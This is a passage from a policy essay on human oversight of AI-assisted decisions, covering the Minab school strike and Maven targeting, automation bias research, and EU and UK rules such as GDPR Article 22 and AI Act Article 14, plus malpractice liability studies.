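In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and thought AI was unlikely to make such a mistake. By September, however, officials involved in the unpublished review had cited old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

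These accounts could all be true. Suppose Maven proposed the site because the database listed it as a naval building. The software would have processed the entry correctly, so Palantir could say that nothing had malfunctioned. But officers who accepted the proposal without looking at a recent image would still have relied on it too much. To apportion blame, investigators would need to find out what the software displayed and what the officers checked.

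The ignored warnings also complicate the charge that officers relied too much on AI. If CNN's sources are right, officers accepted a target from the system while dismissing its warnings that the intelligence was old. Automation bias might explain why they accepted the target but not why they dismissed the warnings. Pressure to produce targets quickly could explain both. If so, training officers to be more sceptical of AI would help less than giving them time to act on the warnings and authority to hold a target back.

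Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. They are probably right, since according to Harici, a Turkish news site, a senior officer had to approve a target before it could join the strike list.

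But this approval provides little evidence of meaningful human control. An officer who trusted the database would have approved the school no matter how carefully he read the entry. The process also failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it did not register the children at the target, even though a fence had separated the school from the base for about ten years. The evidence supports only the second of Article 36's three requirements for each attack, a positive action by a person. The officers lacked adequate information about the target, and nobody has yet answered publicly for the result.

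Changing the language model wouldn't fix this. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The replacement would be no more likely to find the analyst's 2019 note unless someone also connected the tool that contained it.

### How much review a thousand targets allow

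Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control difficult. The number of strikes seems to support this:

86,400 seconds in a day / 1,000 targets = about 86 seconds per target

But this assumes that a single team reviewed everything, one target after another. With 20 teams working in parallel around the clock, each target could have had:

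86 seconds × 20 = 1,720 seconds, or about 29 minutes

If the same teams had spread the work over the 48 hours before the attack, they would have had almost an hour for each target. Staff may also have studied some fixed sites for months. The public figures therefore don't show how much review each target had. The total time people spent on the Minab site may not have been the main problem, because it had several reviews and another hour with the same outdated entry would not have revealed the school.

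The slower pace over the following weeks may be more worrying, because officers presumably found more of these targets during the fighting and had less time to study them. O'Connor reports about 13,000 targets in the first month, or roughly 430 a day, one every 200 seconds. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had also added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war.

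The military could establish how much review took place from records that it may already have:

- when each reviewer opened and closed a target's file, and how many files that person handled in a shift
- the date of the newest image the reviewer opened, which may be older than the newest one available
- who dismissed each warning about old intelligence, and the reason they gave
- whether anyone requested the optional vetting
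- how many proposed targets people rejected at each stage, and why

The second and third of these matter most for Minab. If the reviewers opened only old images, how long they spent on the review hardly matters. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same warning, it did not help officers decide which ones to check first. A better design might keep a fixed site off the strike list until someone had compared it with a recent image, or a named officer had recorded why the attack could not wait.

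Such a rule would require staff, but not necessarily an impossible number. If each comparison took half an hour, checking 430 targets a day would take 215 hours, or about 18 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Finding them might be difficult. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he could barely find people to fill the roles.

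Records can't show how well reviewers recognise a bad target. An armed force could measure this in an exercise that mixes valid targets with planted errors, such as schools and hospitals that an old database entry lists as barracks. These tests should be run only in exercises, because a planted error that everyone missed on a live target list could get people killed.

### The case for AI in targeting

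The school was still in the database partly because the process depended on people copying information from one system to another. The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Software that connected these systems might have passed on the analyst's note. The Decoder reports that some targeting specialists also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything unusual. According to Albergotti, the school could be found in Iranian business listings.

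People also make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A system that sorted the incoming information and reduced the crew's workload might help prevent such errors.

Speed can be essential too. Thomas Withington of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that AI greatly speeds up tracking people through their phones and other electronic signals, when there may be only a short time to strike. This argument is much weaker for a building. The Minab site had been in the same place for more than a decade, and a commander could have waited for a new image without losing the target. Surprise might be a reason to attack many sites at once, but mainly where people or equipment could leave.

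Faster planning could also give officers more time for difficult cases. Suppose a team has 100 staff-hours a day, and planning a strike takes two hours by hand or 15 minutes with software. The team can plan 50 strikes a day by hand. With the software, commanders could choose to plan 400, or to plan the same 50 in 12.5 hours and spend the other 87.5 hours checking them, an extra hour and 45 minutes for each target.

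In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the time saved by faster planning to strike more targets. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of the attacks with military success. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Faster planning evidently did not guarantee enough time for checking targets, though this doesn't prove that checking got less time than before.

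How much people can contribute also depends on what the software does well. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do much better, though better object recognition wouldn't settle whether a building is a school. If people are still more accurate at identifying objects, Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results give some reason to expect that people and software together would outperform either alone. Officers would need to see the images and the conditions in which a sensor recorded them, not just a label such as "vehicle".

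### Testing officers for automation bias

Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it more in national security tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers, who know more about targets but also work under orders and time pressure.

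An armed force could test its officers by giving them target files that are identical except that only some include the system's recommendation. Some files would describe a protected site as military but include a recent image that contradicts the description. If officers approved 20% of these sites without a recommendation and 40% with one, a test with about 80 officers in each group, each judging one such file, would reliably detect the difference. A second test could give some officers five minutes to review a file and others thirty. If the extra time helped only officers who opened the recent image, putting that image on the approval screen would be better than setting a minimum review time.

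### Human judgement or human control

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgement without controlling the weapon manually. This flexibility is useful for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, which may have only seconds to fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot could leave the crew unprotected.

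Critics who demand meaningful human control want a standard that requires more than a signature. Minab gives them a strong argument. The Pentagon's directive concerns weapons that can select or engage targets with some autonomy, while Maven proposes targets for people to approve. The Tomahawk missile that reportedly hit the school flew to a location people had chosen. A policy on the missile's autonomy can therefore do almost nothing about the weakest part of the decision, the outdated information behind the approval. But replacing "judgment" with "control" would not solve this unless the policy also specified what officers must check and how well they must perform.

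NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in 2025, has guidelines that are somewhat more useful for planning software. Its 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. For a system that proposes targets, traceability could mean that an officer can follow each proposal back to the original image and its date. Reliability requires testing within clearly defined uses, so good results at spotting vehicles would not justify using the system to classify buildings. Governability includes being able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

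These principles apply to AI in general and don't set a minimum review time or an acceptable error rate. A team could also nominally satisfy them by showing an image's date to officers who have no time to act on it. At Minab, the software may have worked as intended while the database was wrong, in which case a rule for shutting down faulty AI would not have applied.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an attack causes grave civilian harm. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days that old information had caused the mistake. By then, they had reason to suspect every other target with an equally old entry. A commander reviewing one target at a time could not have fixed this, but someone with authority over the whole list could have suspended those entries until analysts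 rechecked them.

The strongest objection to pausing all strikes is that it could endanger troops. The objection is weaker if the pause covers only strikes on fixed sites with outdated intelligence, because officers could still respond to missile launchers and other immediate threats. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of an operation. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them.

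## Legal tests of human involvement

In civilian life, a court case can depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. People in the EU and the UK have some rights against decisions software makes alone that they don't have when a human decides. Banks and employers therefore have a legal reason to involve a person, and courts and regulators have to work out how much that person must do.

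### Symbolic review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

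Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank could avoid the article by having an officer click to approve every refusal, the article would protect hardly anyone. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidance that a company cannot avoid it by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

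The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company argued that people had made these decisions, because a risk team investigated each case and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its staff did much more than perform a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained how qualified the reviewers were.

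Under the ruling, a company has to prove what its reviewers contributed, and two signatures may not be enough. But the court examined who the reviewers were and what procedure they followed, not how well they told fraud from innocent behaviour. Uber could have offered better evidence by mixing the files of drivers it knew to be innocent into the team's queue and counting how many of those accounts the team kept open. If the team had closed them all, the result would have supported the drivers.

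### When a score is itself the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which software had shaped a decision before anyone reviewed it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and argued that the banks made the lending decisions.

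The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's final step counted, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 because it was not the lender, and the applicant could not learn from the bank how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

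The farm trial supports looking earlier in the process, since the analysts' choice of measure often determined the recommendation they later made. But the court did not define "strongly", and flip rates could help to do so. In the résumé experiment, severely biased recommendations had a flip rate of 81 percentage points, so those participants clearly drew strongly on the AI. The European recruiters and bankers chose the applicant their AI strongly favoured only about 55% of the time, so they probably did not. A court would still have to decide where between these results to set the threshold.

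### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as its use. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. It has five paragraphs:

1. Providers, the companies that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
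3. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.
4. The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:
   - (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
   - (b) remain aware of automation bias
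   - (c) interpret its output correctly
   - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
   - (e) intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure
5. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers this disproportionate.

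Article 26 adds a duty for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Clause (b) requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, not to show that overseers resist it, so a provider might try to satisfy it with a page in the manual and a notice on the screen. In experiments, awareness has done little to protect people. Students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway, and warning people about biased autocomplete suggestions did not stop their opinions from shifting. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on providers, although workload and time pressure at the deployer can also cause the bias.

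The two-person rule requires more, but its value depends on whether the two people judge independently. If they do, and each misses 60% of false matches, both miss 36% of them. If the second person sees the first person's approval and usually agrees, the figure stays close to 60%. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that reviewers avoid this influence when they work in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions. Article 14 requires separate verification but does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

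The EU had planned to apply these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Article 14 therefore does not yet apply to the hiring and lending software that European companies use, but Article 22 of the GDPR does.

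### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

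Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach. A British bank can now let software refuse loans without human involvement if the bank provides the safeguards and uses no sensitive data.

Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. This could give businesses certainty, but it also lets a minister classify a type of review as meaningful without evidence that the reviewers affect the outcome.

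The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass that test even if the officer who could have objected never opened the file, whereas "involvement" in Article 22A requires more than an opportunity.

In the UK, how much human involvement is enough is mainly a matter for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, it is critical that a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect. That person also needs to be competent and free to change it. On this view, a manager's review of last month's refusals does not count as meaningful involvement in those decisions, even if it reveals many mistakes.

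The ICO published updated draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until the end of May. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising when they have to judge for themselves how much influence counts as real.

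In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that existing UK law leaves people unprotected. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and time to act on that view.

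The committee's wording comes close to describing the problem that experiments have measured, which is that a reviewer with full authority can still hold an opinion that came from the software. The farm trial showed that an organisation could not establish its reviewers' independence just by asking them.

These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

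### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require meaningful human input.

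Green argues that the policies provide false reassurance because they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of those who chose the algorithm.

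Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS describes, fits this argument. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. A law that only required a human check would have changed little, since the scheme already formally required one.

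Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could proceed only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved this justification. It could not justify an algorithm by saying that caseworkers review the output unless evidence showed that they could catch the algorithm's mistakes.

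The evidence for Green's first step is strong in some settings and weaker in others. People often fail to catch an AI's mistakes, but in the pooled experiments they improved on the AI's results when they were better at the task than the AI was. The second step, that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, is harder to test because it requires knowing what those governments would have done without the rules. Some might have automated the decisions completely.

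Requiring proof could also favour existing practice. An agency does not usually have to prove that its officials work well without software, even if their decisions are inconsistent. If it had to meet a high standard before introducing better software, the officials' mistakes could continue to harm people. The agency could reduce this problem by measuring how well officials decide without software and requiring the new process to do better, rather than meet an ideal standard.

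### Checking the overseers

Johann Laux starts from similar evidence that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but wants to build institutions that expect this. Democracies do not assume that officials are honest and capable. They limit terms of office, publish records and let courts overturn decisions, and these signs of distrust give citizens better grounds for trust. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust". The EDPS summarises six principles, which a bank could apply as follows:

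- **Justification:** the bank writes a report explaining why it needs the software and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they do not grow too close to the lending department.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies oversee the software instead of one.
- **Limited competence:** each overseer has a narrow mandate, so that nobody controls the whole process.
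- **Accountability in court:** applicants can challenge decisions before a judge.
- **Transparency:** the bank discloses how oversight works, whether it is real or symbolic, and the results of tests of the overseers' performance.

Laux's principles answer Green only in part. Rotating out an officer who cannot recognise the software's mistakes may bring in another who cannot either. A committee can approve a bad recommendation as readily as one person if all its members have read the same score. Laux acknowledges that the principles would not guarantee risk-free AI. Publishing test results is the most useful of them for Green's purpose, because it would show whether the others had made any difference.

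The EDPS also warns that institutionalised distrust may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. It bases this on the Joint Research Centre's study of recruiters and bankers, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer from the same organisation may do so too.

The EDPS adopts the four conditions of effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (power to intervene, information, agency and fitting intentions) and stresses that organisations are responsible for enabling operators to meet them. In Poland, an algorithm used by employment offices between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A better explanation of the category would not have helped advisers whose managers had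 forbidden them to change it.

The EDPS wants organisations to presume a process is automated where operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to design oversight accordingly. It also recommends external audits of how far operators depend on the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. To tell whether this was automation bias, an auditor would also have to check how often officers accepted the tool's incorrect assessments.

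The EDPS's document is guidance, not a legal interpretation. It concludes that regulators and organisations urgently need standard metrics for how well human oversight performs, but proposes none.

### The person affected by the decision

Most of these rules concern the reviewer's training, authority and information. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight also focuses on the reviewer, such as whether a judge or recruiter exercises sound judgement, and tends to neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

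UK law makes these two protections alternatives. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI strongly influences them. If software alone refuses a loan to the applicant whose income fell during parental leave, the bank must let her make representations and contest the refusal. But if an officer reviews the file properly and overlooks the new payslips, Article 22C gives the applicant neither right. The EU's Article 22 has the same structure.

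She may have other remedies. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), on the British public sector, notes that wider data protection law and other rules often require human review and transparency outside Article 22. But she may not know that software had any part in the refusal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It wants organisations that use systems with significant effects to say so and explain what the AI is for, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026).

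A right to an explanation of a decision does not include a right to change it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in some decisions, but not a right to have someone reconsider the result.

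Some researchers have therefore worked on recourse, which means telling people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. A bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £3,000 more. That would help someone who could raise her income, but this applicant has already raised hers, so she needs a way to correct the bank's information and someone who can act on the correction. The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms and continuous feedback from affected people, partly because these people notice mistakes that developers and auditors miss.

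A British public authority's decision can also be challenged in court if the decision-maker did not take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. This rule comes from the *Tameside* case in the 1970s. The education secretary had overruled a council's decision to keep its grammar schools, doubting that it could select pupils in time. The House of Lords found that he had not established whether the council could make a reasonable selection without the teachers' help.

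Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An official who refused a benefit without asking how the software performs for people with irregular incomes might fail this test. The test would apply even where a human was meaningfully involved, which makes it valuable to people who have lost the safeguards in Article 22C.

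The standard is low, however, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an official relies on the AI, the more important information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision. Under either approach, the rule does not apply to private banks and employers.

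### Liability for overriding AI

A reviewer with the authority to override an AI may still have a good reason not to. Bettelheim's November Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), reports on mock-jury research that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and another in which a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

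| What jurors learned in the brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who also learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

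The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment does not show that jurors punish all overrides. Jurors also had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed, since this suggests that a careful radiologist could have seen it. But a radiologist does not know beforehand which of her overrides will be wrong. No injured patient can sue her for correctly ignoring a false alarm, and when she misses a bleed, she is in a better position if the AI missed it too.

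This could make it sensible for the radiologist to investigate almost everything the AI flags. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 9 of these and 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of its 59 flags, or about 15%, are right. If she orders another examination for all 59 patients, she protects herself, but 50 of them undergo it unnecessarily. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine.

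Another experiment separates the effect of AI advice from that of the treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had suffered harm from chemotherapy. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

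| American adults' average ratings | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor scored 0.42 points higher when she gave the dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. German doctors also rated the doses, and German courts appoint experts from their profession. They rated the nonstandard dose about 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the difference in their ratings was smaller and could be due to chance.

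Tacconelli and colleagues compare accepting advice with rejecting it, and conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is encouraging for hospitals that want doctors to adopt AI, but less so for human oversight, because the same ratings suggest that departing from the AI's advice can make a treatment look less reasonable. The ratings may not predict verdicts, however, since real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

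How a doctor works with the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 follow-up study involving another missed brain bleed, with nearly 300 mock jurors according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. About 75% found the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

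In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the AI's answer did not make doctors better at catching its mistakes. The extra reading might therefore help a radiologist in court without making her patients safer. A hospital that adopts it for legal reasons should still measure whether it improves diagnoses.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A shield could make the imbalance worse if it covered doctors who follow bad advice but not those who reject good advice. The jury experiments better support disclosure, since participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI made mistakes.

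Liability also tends to fall on the person nearest to the decision. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI suppliers, hospitals or regulators. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure and protect the system around them, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

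### What counts as proof

The rules and proposals differ in what an organisation has to show, and in whether it has to test its reviewers.

| Rule or proposal | What an organisation has to show | Test with real reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reviewers do more than a symbolic act and can change the decision | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design lets people understand, override and stop it | Not explicitly required |
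| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D, as the ICO reads them | A person has real influence before the decision applies | Not required |
| *Tameside* duty, as Huq reads it | The official knew enough about the AI's reliability | Not required |
| EDPS guidance | Regular audits, including of how far operators depend on the system | Recommended in effect, with no set standard |
| Laux's principles | A justification and the results of tests of oversight | Required |
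| Green's proposal | Evidence that oversight works, before public approval | Required |

Only the two academic proposals would clearly require a test. The AI Act comes closest among the laws, because a provider could hardly show that people can oversee its system "effectively" without watching some of them try. The technical standards that support the Act could make this explicit. Currently, a provider can point to its documentation, and a deployer can point to training records and job descriptions, which even an officer who approves everything can have.

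According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations that use automated decision-making in recruitment to test it regularly and review it for bias every month. Employers can establish whether recruiters are correcting the software's bias only if they also compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions.

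Making tests compulsory raises reasonable objections. A small employer may review too few applications to measure anyone's performance, and a decision between two good candidates may have no right answer to test against. A company could also pass by planting only obvious errors in its test. Suppliers could address the small numbers by running tests with staff from many customers, and regulators could make tests harder to game by supplying cases that companies had not seen. The requirement could apply only to organisations that rely on human review to justify their systems or to avoid giving people the right to contest decisions. These organisations already claim that their reviewers make a difference, so it is fair to ask how many known errors the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.
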